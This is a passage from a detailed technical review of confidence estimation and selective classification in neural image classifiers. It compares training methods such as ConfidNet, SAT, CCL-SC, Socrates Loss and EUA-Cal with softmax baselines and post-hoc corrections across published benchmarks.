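Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, looked for a trade-off in 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. Across all of them, accuracy had almost no correlation with ECE. Classifiers with a higher AUROC for detecting errors tended to have a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44.

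The correlations were strong within families of similar networks, but their direction varied. As networks in the DLA family became larger and more accurate, their AUROC improved and their ECE got worse. The opposite happened in the XCiT family. AUROC and ECE tended to improve together among 33 ResNets (correlation −0.74), while a better AUROC tended to come with a worse ECE among 28 XCiTs (0.76). A study of only one family could therefore have found a trade-off or its reverse.

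Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they were trained with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's output probabilities. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and it improved both AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training or pretraining on a larger dataset did. It often helped even when the network being copied had worse confidence estimates than the one learning from it.

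Some Vision Transformers did best on every measure of uncertainty. One reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about. Other Vision Transformers with similar designs did not share this advantage, and Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of the training produced it.

Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of the classifiers but tended to lower it for those that needed a temperature above 1. That may explain why AUROC fell for Zhu and colleagues, who worked with overconfident networks.

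EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC, although it was one of the more accurate networks. It could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while a less accurate Vision Transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Cattelan and Silva removed most of this deficit without retraining, which suggests that it was not an unavoidable result of higher accuracy. They measured excess AURC as a fraction of what a random order would give. Their logit normalisation lowered it from 0.44 to 0.17 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, while it stayed at 0.18 for VGG16, an older and less accurate network. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, selective performance after this correction depended almost entirely on accuracy. The logits already contained the information needed to rank the answers, as with Heng and Soh's logit gap.

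Galil and colleagues' correlations come from finished models, so they cannot establish how changing a given network's training would affect it. Architecture, data, augmentation and training length differ between families, and any of them could affect both accuracy and confidence. Public collections also over-represent models that their developers tuned for accuracy. Hardly any were trained to make their confidence track their errors, so the absence of a trade-off among them is weak evidence about how adding such an objective would affect accuracy. The matched pairs for distillation are stronger evidence, though a distilled network also learns from a second network. A direct answer requires training the same network with and without the new objective, several times each.

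### Reporting the comparison fairly

A Pareto plot puts error rate on one axis and an uncertainty measure on the other. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues recommend plotting the whole course of training this way, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) does so for a network on CIFAR-10, with a point for every tenth training pass. This shows whether a method reaches combinations that the baseline never reaches or only stops at a different point on the same curve. Researchers should still use validation data to choose a checkpoint.

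Error rate and ECE are not enough on their own. A classifier that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of zero, as classifier A did, and so reach the front even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration can look state-of-the-art unless papers also report a measure such as average cross-entropy on test data. AUROC for errors would also reveal this problem.

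When two methods differ in accuracy, comparing checkpoints with the same error rate helps separate differences in confidence from differences in accuracy. The baseline should also get temperature scaling, since otherwise an improvement attributed to a new loss may be one that adjusting a single parameter could achieve. Stopping the more accurate network early to match error rates also changes its confidence, so papers should report the results at the end of training too.

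It matters as much that both methods get the same number of training passes, learning-rate schedule and labelled data, and a similar search for good settings. EUAT's lower error rates, for example, may partly come from a drop in the learning rate that its baselines did not get. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) plots average cross-entropy or ECE against computation. It compares ways of improving a 7-billion-parameter language model's confidence estimates on five datasets, including pairing it with a smaller model. The pair was on the Pareto front in all ten plots, and temperature scaling, which needs almost no extra computation, was on it in eight.

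## Training in two phases

ConfidNet, EUAT and CLUE all start with ordinary cross-entropy and introduce their own objective later. One reason is that a classifier has to exist before anyone can label its mistakes. Another is that early mistakes don't show which images are hard, because an untrained network with 100 classes gets about 99% of images wrong, whether they are clear or ambiguous.

Another reason is that a network can earn a reward for uncertainty without learning the classes. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues saw this when they applied self-adaptive training (SAT), which adds an abstain class, to the Food-101 photographs without a cross-entropy phase. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 13.5% with a standard deviation of 30.3 points. Because accuracy can't be negative, one run must have reached about 68% and the other four must have ended at zero. Guessing would have scored 1%, so those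 four networks must have chosen the abstain class for every image. Their calibration errors imply about 99% confidence in that choice.

This can happen because SAT's target moves. If the network keeps giving the label a probability of 1%, the target falls from 1 to 0.08 over 25 passes, and the loss then mainly rewards abstaining. A cross-entropy phase lets the network learn the classes before the target starts to move.

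### Three schedules

The second phase can change different parts of the system:

| Schedule | Example | What the second phase trains |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the classifier and train a head | ConfidNet | Only the added confidence estimator, so the answers stay the same |
| Warm up, then switch the loss | SAT | The whole network, on all the training data |
| Fine-tune on current errors | EUAT | The whole network, on its mistakes and an equal number of right answers |

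The second phase can't improve a frozen classifier. Switching the loss can improve the classifier or damage it. Fine-tuning on current errors also depends on how many remain.

### CCL-SC: separating mistakes in the features

Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, switch the loss halfway through training. Their method, CCL-SC, works on the network's internal features and uses the ordinary softmax score as its confidence. They prove that a loss for selective classification has an upper bound that grows with the variance of the features within each class, which suggests that reducing this variance should help.

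Contrastive learning pulls the feature vectors of related examples together and pushes others apart. CCL-SC chooses these examples by checking the network's answers. For a photograph of a cat, the related examples are cats that the network classified correctly, and the others are images that it mistook for cats. The loss for the photograph is

L_CSC = −(κ / |P|) Σ_{j in P} log [ exp(z·z_j / τ) / (exp(z·z_j / τ) + Σ_{n in N} exp(z·z_n / τ)) ]

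Here κ is the softmax score, z is the photograph's feature vector scaled to length 1, P contains the correctly classified cats, N contains the images mistaken for cats, and τ is 0.1. Suppose κ is 0.95 and the photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to one correctly classified cat and 0.8 to a dog that the network mistook for a cat. The loss is 0.30. If training lowers the similarity to the dog to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. The factor κ gives more weight to examples the network is confident about.

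A single batch contains few mistakes of any particular kind, so CCL-SC stores features from earlier batches in two queues, one for correct predictions and one for incorrect ones. A slowly updated copy of the network computes these features, which keeps them comparable from batch to batch. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network trains for 150 epochs with cross-entropy alone, then for another 150 with cross-entropy plus a multiple of L_CSC, which takes effect once the queues are full. Although the loss changes halfway, Wu and colleagues call this one-stage training because all layers train together throughout.

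These are the error rates in percent for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. Every method uses the softmax score to decide when to abstain:

| Coverage | Cross-entropy | SAT | SAT with entropy term | CCL-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.19 | 26.98 | 26.96 | 26.55 |
| 80% | 17.09 | 16.64 | 16.71 | 16.07 |
| 60% | 7.71 | 7.54 | 7.51 | 6.83 |
| 40% | 2.18 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.29 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

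CCL-SC did best at high coverage, and SAT did best at 40% coverage. Much of CCL-SC's advantage comes from its higher accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, it made 64 fewer errors than the cross-entropy network when neither abstained, and 82 fewer at 80% coverage.

Wu and colleagues addressed this concern on ImageNet by stopping CCL-SC after 100 of its 150 passes, when its error rate was 27.31%, nearly equal to the 27.27% for SAT with the entropy term. CCL-SC still had slightly lower error rates at coverages from 20% to 80%. At 40% coverage, for example, its error rate was 3.35%, compared with 3.77% for SAT. At 10% coverage, its error rate was higher, at 0.68% compared with 0.55%.

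Switching after 50, 100 or 150 passes gave similar results on CIFAR-100, but switching at pass 250 gave an error rate of 0.94% at 10% coverage, worse than the 0.58% for cross-entropy alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little time to converge. It may also be because a network that has nearly memorised the training set makes few mistakes, so the queue of wrong answers refills slowly.

### Socrates Loss

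Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues argue that switching losses makes training unstable. They find two-phase methods accurate but poorly calibrated, and methods with a single loss stable but often less accurate. Their alternative, Socrates Loss, uses one formula from the first pass to the last. It adds an unknown class to the softmax and combines ideas from SAT and focal loss:

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ · [ t · log p_y + β · (1 − t) · log p_u ]

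Here p_y is the probability of the labelled class and p_u that of the unknown class. The formula has three moving parts:

- **The focal factor**, (1 − p_y)^γ, shrinks the loss on examples that the network already fits.
- **The adaptive target**, t, starts at 1 and follows the network's past predictions. On each pass it becomes α · t + (1 − α) · p_y.
- **The dynamic penalty**, β, is the largest probability outside the labelled class minus p_u. It is zero when the unknown class has that largest probability, and positive when some wrong class has more probability than the unknown class.

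The penalty teaches the network to put its doubt in the unknown class. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts animals into predators and non-predators. All the images below have the label "predator", and γ is 2. The top three rows follow their examples, and the bottom row adds a confident mistake:

| Predator, non-predator, unknown | t | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
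| 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.585 |

The right class has the same probability in both middle rows, but the loss is higher when most of the remaining probability is on the wrong class.

The paper also gives two proofs. The first shows that Socrates Loss has smaller gradients than cross-entropy once confidence is high, and the second relates the loss to cross-entropy minus a multiple of the predictive entropy. Both assume t = 1, which removes the term for the unknown class, so they cover only the focal part of the loss.

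### Which part does the work

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time on CIFAR-100. These are the validation results in percent:

| Loss | VGG-16, accuracy | VGG-16, ECE | ResNet-110, accuracy | ResNet-110, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Socrates Loss | 71.7 | 3.3 | 78.4 | 2.6 |
| β fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 4.5 | 78.0 | 5.1 |
| No focal factor | 72.6 | 11.9 | 78.2 | 9.3 |
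| Cross-entropy | 72.4 | 13.0 | 78.8 | 9.5 |

The focal factor accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. The paper also reports an ECE of 7.4% on VGG-16 and 7.6% on ResNet-110 for a version without the adaptive target. However, those results almost exactly match the paper's separate focal-loss baselines, which used different values of γ from Socrates Loss, so this comparison seems to have changed γ as well as the target.

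The paper's experiments with α include a cleaner test. At α = 1 the target never moves, so the unknown class's term vanishes, leaving only focal loss with an unused extra output. On VGG-16, with γ = 2 as in the full loss, accuracy was 71.7% and ECE was 3.4%, practically the same as with the full loss. Even at the chosen value of α = 0.999, the target can't fall below 0.74 in 300 passes, so the unknown class never gets much weight. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues prefer 0.999 because calibration fluctuated less during training.

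Lower values of α give the unknown class more influence, but without a warm-up they prevented the VGG-16 from learning. The network reached 58.1% accuracy at α = 0.9 and 34.8% at α = 0.8. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, the best setting was α = 1, so the "Socrates" result for that network comes from focal loss with γ = 4. The search for the focal-loss baseline only went up to γ = 3.

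### Are two-phase methods unstable and badly calibrated?

The main evidence against two-phase training comes from test results after 300 passes, or 50 for the pre-trained vision transformer. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset and network | Socrates | CCL-SC | SAT | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3, 3.5 | 72.4, 11.9 | 66.1, 12.2 | 72.1, 13.2 | 72.1, 3.0 |
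| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.4, 2.9 | 77.9, 10.4 | 75.4, 8.6 | 77.8, 10.2 | 77.6, 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.4, 4.4 | 87.9, 9.6 | 88.3, 9.0 | 88.5, 9.1 | 88.5, 4.7 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 77.7, 0.8 | 73.6, 6.6 | 13.5, 81.0 | 78.3, 7.3 | 78.4, 2.3 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.3, 2.5 | 19.6, 0.6 | 97.2, 0.6 | 97.2, 1.6 | 97.2, 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained vision transformer | 91.8, 5.3 | 92.5, 0.6 | 71.3, 1.5 | 71.0, 1.5 | 74.5, 7.6 |

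On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, networks trained with Socrates Loss are far better calibrated than those trained with CCL-SC or SAT. But plain cross-entropy gives a higher ECE than CCL-SC or SAT, so the overconfidence of these two-phase methods seems to carry over from their first phase rather than come from the switch. Temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence from the cross-entropy network, which then had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the one trained with Socrates Loss. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to CCL-SC or SAT.

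The paper did apply temperature scaling to Socrates Loss, where it raised the ECE from 3.5% to 9.4% on VGG-16. The paper explains that temperature scaling is designed for overconfident networks, but a temperature below 1 can also correct underconfidence. The last two columns differ in accuracy, which temperature scaling can't change, so they probably come from separately trained networks.

SAT's accuracy is probably higher than this table shows. The four Food-101 runs with zero accuracy show that the study counts choosing the abstain class as an error. Wu and colleagues trained SAT on CIFAR-100 with the same network design, number of passes and switching point, and its accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 66.1% in this table. For cross-entropy and CCL-SC, the accuracies in the two studies differ by only about one point.

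The evidence for instability is mixed too. The losses of SAT and CCL-SC spiked and their ECE fluctuated when the training objective changed. The spikes in loss are partly automatic, because adding a term changes the total even if the network stays the same. The fluctuations in ECE are better evidence that the switch disturbed the network.

Some runs also failed with methods that don't train in two phases. CCL-SC failed in all five runs on SVHN, but the averages and standard deviations imply that focal loss also collapsed in two of five runs on SVHN, an adaptive version of focal loss in one, and meta-calibration, another method with a single loss, in four. SAT failed on Food-101 without a first phase, which is an argument for warming up.

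With the pre-trained vision transformer, CCL-SC had higher accuracy than Socrates Loss (92.5% against 91.8%) and a lower ECE (0.6% against 5.3%). Socrates Loss left this network underconfident. The cross-entropy baseline was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 19 points in accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much the contrastive term contributed. CCL-SC also made twice as many weight updates per pass through the training data, because it used batches of 64 images while Socrates Loss used 128.

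A more basic limitation is that the study measures calibration, whereas CCL-SC and SAT were built to rank answers for selective classification. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues leave selective classification with Socrates Loss to future work. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest caution about the loss's focal factor. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 trained with focal loss had an error rate of 5.05% on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence, compared with 0.58% for cross-entropy and 0.36% for CCL-SC. A method can therefore have a better ECE than CCL-SC and still be much worse for a user who wants the model to answer only the safest cases.

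### Using an early network as an anchor

Two-phase training can also use the first phase as a source of uncertainty estimates. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that ECE was lowest early in training, and that later passes increased accuracy slightly and overconfidence much more. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 was best calibrated at pass 60 of 200. They saw the same pattern when fine-tuning a vision transformer and the language model Llama 3.

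In the first phase, EUA-Cal trains the network with cross-entropy until the pass with the best validation ECE, then saves a frozen copy. The second phase adds two terms to cross-entropy, each of which keeps the current predictions close to a set of reference probabilities. For the first term, these are the frozen network's predictions. For the second, they are computed from the similarities between each example's early features and the average features of every class.

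The effect of the prediction term follows from its formula, α · Σ p_k^early log(p_k^early / p_k). Together with cross-entropy, it is lowest on a training example when the network outputs

p = (y + α · p^early) / (1 + α)

where y is 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. With α = 0.2, the best probability for the label is 0.998 if the early network gave it 0.99, and 0.93 if the early network gave it 0.60. Label smoothing lowers the target by the same amount for both examples. EUA-Cal lowers it more for the one that the early network found difficult, so it may do less harm to the ranking.

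Xie and colleagues tested whether the anchor has to be early by replacing it with a later, more accurate network. These are the results in percent:

| Training | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.8 | 9.2 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Late anchor | 78.1 | 6.2 | 80.1 | 9.7 |
| Early anchor | 77.7 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 3.6 |

Even the late anchor improved calibration, so some of the benefit comes from learning from another network's probabilities. The early anchor improved it much more, but the late anchor gave higher accuracy on the image data.

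The main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which fits a single number, so they don't show whether the second phase does better than that. They also don't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs Xie and colleagues report are for recognising images from other datasets.

### Refine, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues respond to the same pattern by ignoring calibration until training is over. In the first phase, they train as usual and stop when refinement error, the loss that recalibration can't remove, is lowest. In the second, they fit a temperature. The weights don't change after the first phase, so there is no switch of losses to disturb them.

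Fitting a temperature after every pass to estimate refinement error takes little time, because cross-entropy is convex in 1/T. Its slope never decreases as 1/T grows, so a program can find the minimum by repeatedly halving the interval in which the slope changes sign.

Berta and colleagues trained two network designs ten times on each of three image datasets. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss more consistently than stopping at the highest validation accuracy. On tabular data, stopping by accuracy often left the test loss high even after temperature scaling.

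Early networks are not always the best calibrated. In Berta and colleagues' model with two Gaussian classes, weakening the penalty on large weights has an effect similar to training longer. Calibration error reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, as it does in image networks. But when a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement error usually reached its minimum first. On such data, an early anchor could preserve the wrong probabilities. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered this model's cross-entropy after recalibration by up to 25%, but often by much less.

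A small validation set can make the choice of training pass noisy, and the learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength affect how calibration error develops. A single temperature does little to change the ranking of predictions by confidence, so any improvement in finding errors has to come from choosing a better-refined network.

### The control that a second phase needs

A second phase gives a network more training, often at a lower learning rate, and both can improve accuracy whatever the loss. In their ablation study, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, halving the learning rate every 25 passes. Between passes 150 and 300, its validation accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.4%, and its ECE rose from 10.3% to 13.0%. If researchers introduced a new loss at pass 150 and compared the result with the network saved at that point, they could attribute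 to the new loss two points of accuracy and some overconfidence that cross-entropy would have produced anyway.

The right control trains two copies of the network saved at the switch, one with the new objective and one with cross-entropy alone. Both runs need the same learning rates, batch size and number of weight updates. Matching the number of passes over the data is not enough for a method like EUAT, which trains on a small, changing selection of examples. A method that freezes the classifier doesn't need this control for accuracy, because the classifier's predictions can't change.

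Wu and colleagues come close to this standard. On CIFAR-100, they train their cross-entropy baseline with the same number of passes and learning-rate schedule as CCL-SC, and the remaining difference in error rate is 0.6 points. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested the same pair and found that the second phase raised accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered ECE by 1.3 points. Mendes and colleagues did not include such a control in their experiments on EUAT, and EUA-Cal needs one too. The published EUA-Cal algorithm runs the second phase for the full planned number of passes after the early network is ready, so a cross-entropy baseline trained for only that number would get less training.

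## Comparisons across methods and datasets

Researchers who introduce a training method choose their own networks, datasets and measures, and few include every necessary control. Several research groups have instead tested many methods under one protocol. They found that no trained score beats the softmax score in every test, and that the scores that do best on one dataset often fall behind on another.

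### Ordinary images, corrupted images and new classes

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from research communities that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. On small convolutional networks, they tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output against the softmax score and Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. The table gives AURC × 1,000 on ordinary test images, in most cases averaged over five runs:

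| Score | iWildCam (camera traps) | BREEDS (ImageNet classes in groups) | CAMELYON (tissue slides) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Softmax score, averaged over dropout passes | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |
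| Deep Gamblers, reserve | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax score with dropout | 54.8 | 7.05 | 4.30 | 66.3 | 5.29 | 4.63 |

ConfidNet's AURC was half the plain softmax score's on the tissue slides but more than twice as high on the camera-trap photographs. Averaging the softmax over 50 dropout passes per image beat the plain score on all six datasets. Jaeger and colleagues count both the plain and averaged scores as softmax baselines, so the "simple" baseline that no published method consistently beat includes the 50-pass average.

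Jaeger and colleagues write that one of these baselines was best or close to best on every ordinary test set except the tissue slides, where Deep Gamblers' reserve had a clearly lower AURC. Results on the tissue slides varied so much that they trained ten networks instead of five. The reserve's advantage disappeared under a shift in the data, where its AURC was 0.218 and the softmax score's was 0.143.

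The bottom row supports Feng and colleagues' advice to keep the special training but discard the extra output. Networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss had the lowest AURC on three datasets when they used the softmax score with dropout.

The softmax baselines did worse mainly on images of unknown classes. When a CIFAR-100 network also received TinyImageNet photographs, the largest logit had an AURC of 0.270, compared with 0.321 for the softmax score (lower is better). On CIFAR-100 images alone, the largest logit was worse, at 0.088 compared with 0.070.

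Jaeger and colleagues also tested a pretrained vision transformer, but not with ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers or DeVries and Taylor's method, so their evidence against these methods comes only from small convolutional networks. Monte Carlo dropout was less dependable with the transformer. On the shifted tissue slides, its AURC was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for the plain softmax score.

In the transformer results, rounding made the softmax score look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the score rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17, so all predictions past that point are tied. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for errors from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network. A new method could therefore beat the 32-bit score by nine points and still be no better than the same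 softmax score computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

Traub and colleagues reused this benchmark and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which methods ranked highest on most datasets. The ranking under either measure was stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the test data does not explain the differences. They still advise against choosing a method by its average rank alone, because a method whose rank varies a lot can have a worse average than a neighbour that it beats significantly in a direct comparison.

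### Medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, ranging from tiny tissue images to high-resolution retinal photographs. To keep differences between classifiers from affecting the comparison, they used the same design and the same dropout during training for every network, including those that used the plain softmax score. They argue that a baseline trained without dropout would mix the effect of regularisation with the effect of the score.

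No other score tested, including ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, Trust Score and ensembles of three networks, consistently beat the softmax score at detecting errors. The scores performed far better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but missed many mistakes at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Ensembles classified better on all six datasets but did not consistently improve the AUROC for detecting errors. This measure may understate their benefit, because an ensemble that corrects the easiest mistakes leaves harder ones to detect.

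The study by Bernhardt and colleagues is a weak test of ConfidNet in particular. They trained ConfidNet's head but did not fine-tune the classifier's encoder, and that fine-tuning produced all of ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-100 in the five-run study. They also left ConfidNet out when they repeated the experiments with two other network designs, because of the computation it required.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

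The largest comparison is by Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. Their main measure divides a method's error rate on the answered inputs by the error rate of always guessing the most common class on those same inputs. The best and worst methods on problems with more than two classes scored as follows:

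| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten, average softmax score | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, softmax score | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Second network trained to rank errors (SELE) | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Second network trained to predict the loss (REG) | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble ranked first at every coverage level. Its error was about 8% lower than the single network's, in relative terms, at both 99% and 70% coverage, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from more accurate answers rather than from better selection of which ones to give.

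SELE and REG train the classifier on half of the training data and use the other half to learn where it fails. At 99% coverage, where abstaining has little effect, their relative error was already about 30% higher than the single network's. Holding out that many labels therefore seems to have increased error more than the learned score reduced it.

Between 8 and 14 methods, depending on the coverage, were in the top group, with no statistically significant differences among them. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet did significantly worse than the leaders at least once when they used their own outputs. Self-adaptive training never did, whether or not it used its own output. The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Pugnana and colleagues also trained each method only once per dataset, so their resampling captures chance in the test data but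 not the variation between training runs.

They also fed the image classifiers pure random noise, which an ideal system would always decline to classify. No method did so on every dataset. Averaged over the target coverages, an ensemble using predictive entropy classified 22% of the noise images, and one using the average softmax score classified 35%. On a dataset of kidney cells, most methods classified nearly all of the noise images.

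### Repairing the softmax score after training

Cattelan and Silva argue that any method that requires retraining should have to beat a softmax score with the best available post-hoc correction. Their logit normalisation clearly improved the ranking of answers for 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers. The other 26 already ranked their answers about as well as those 58 did after normalisation.

The details of the correction matter, as the results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network with the worst ranking, show (lower is better):

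| Confidence score | Fraction of a random order's excess AURC |
|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.44 |
| After temperature scaling fitted by cross-entropy | 0.35 |
| After temperature scaling fitted by AURC | 0.20 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.19 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.17 |

Temperature scaling was much more competitive when Cattelan and Silva fitted it for ranking instead of calibration. The logit gap removed most of the deficit without tuning, but it made the ranking slightly worse for VGG16, whose softmax score was already good. To avoid such losses, Cattelan and Silva use the softmax score whenever a correction does not help on held-out images.

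Normalising the logits also helped on corrupted photographs. A ResNet-50 classified 80.9% of clean images correctly. Under moderate corruption, it could match that accuracy on the 41% of images with the highest softmax scores, or on the 48% with the highest confidence scores computed from normalised logits.

It is still unclear how much of the trained methods' advantage would survive this correction. ConfidNet, self-adaptive training and the correctness ranking loss all predate it, and the EUAT experiments used isotonic regression as their post-hoc baseline. Two earlier results give a partial answer:

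- Gains in accuracy survive, because normalisation leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet100, most of the advantage of self-adaptive training was of this kind.
- Gains in ranking may survive when the ordinary network has no fault to repair. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation did little for networks trained with plain cross-entropy and no label smoothing. The correctness ranking loss clearly improved the ranking of one such network.

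Accuracy and AURC match closely after normalisation, but special training could still help, because the 84 classifiers differ so widely in accuracy that a moderate improvement in ranking would barely change the overall pattern. A direct test would compare an ordinary and a specially trained network after normalising the logits of both.

### Adding a feature distance

Normalisation uses only the logits. CANARY, a method that Shin and Kim introduced in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), also uses the classifier's internal features, without any training. It works in four steps:

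1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. On a vision transformer with 768 features, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the softmax score to percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images. A low value means that the image is unusual.
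4. Combine them as w · log s_m + (1 − w) · log s_r, with the weight w chosen on validation images.

Suppose two images both have s_m = 0.5, but s_r is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With w = 0.7, their combined scores are −0.69 and −1.87, so the second ranks far lower. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.69 and −0.89.

The method removes the main directions because Shin and Kim found that distances based on how well the classes separate add little to the softmax score, since the classifier's last layer already uses that information. The remaining directions can show that an image is unusual for its predicted class. The method can't catch an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class.

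Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other post-hoc scores on corrupted ImageNet photographs, on photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and on drawings and other renditions. The averages for three networks were:

| Network | Excess AURC × 1,000: softmax, CANARY | AUGRC × 1,000: softmax, CANARY | AUROC (%): softmax, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2, 57.8 | 98.2, 98.0 | 85.4, 85.5 |
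| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4, 56.9 | 96.1, 95.1 | 85.3, 85.8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5, 78.0 | 155.3, 153.3 | 83.2, 84.1 |

CANARY matched or beat the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests across five networks, and the three losses were negligible. However, 375 of the tests use the same photographs with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, so they are not independent. Shin and Kim also report that the gains are small for networks whose softmax score is already good, and show that the score's quality on clean images predicts the size of the gain.

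Their 19 alternatives include neither normalised logits nor the logit gap. Both CANARY and normalisation help most where the softmax score is weak, so some of CANARY's advantage could come from fixing the same fault that normalisation fixes. Shin and Kim write that no score computed from logits consistently beats the softmax score, but Cattelan and Silva's normalisation, with the fallback to the softmax score, is nearly a counterexample.

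### Mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

A deployed classifier has to handle both its own mistakes and inputs that belong to none of its classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two thresholds, one on the softmax score and one on a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The classifier answers only if an input passes both.

On ImageNet with a vision transformer, adding a score based on feature distance lowered AURC from 0.098 to 0.077 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training classes, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 when they were similar. The softmax score remained among the best choices for a system with a single threshold.

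Part of the improvement is automatic, because the measure uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second threshold can never make the result worse. In a stricter test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on other data. The F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of familiar inputs answered correctly, rose from 24.4 with the softmax score alone to 26.0 with both scores. With thresholds chosen on the test data, it would have risen from 27.2 to 31.9.

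The same paper includes a rare independent test of the correctness ranking loss, which an existing training recipe combined with data augmentation and a search for flat minima. When Li and colleagues removed the ranking loss from this recipe, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.4% to 80.7% and the joint AURC improved slightly. The ranking loss may therefore duplicate the benefits of the other techniques, although it helped when Moon and colleagues added it to plain cross-entropy.

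Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented a wide range of Bayesian, evidential and other estimators on ImageNet. They found that none produced in practice the separate estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity that some researchers hope for. Performance was levelling off on tasks that need only an overall estimate of uncertainty, while the specialised tasks were harder. They therefore recommend choosing an estimator for the specific task. Jaeger and colleagues had seen the same lack of separation with Monte Carlo dropout, where the measure intended for unfamiliarity had no general advantage on shifted data.

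### Large pretrained models

The same question now arises for models that can attempt tasks they were not specifically trained on. *FailSAE* (2026) trains a head to sort the predictions of vision-language models into four groups: correct answers, errors on familiar images, errors on unfamiliar images, and errors on adversarial images.

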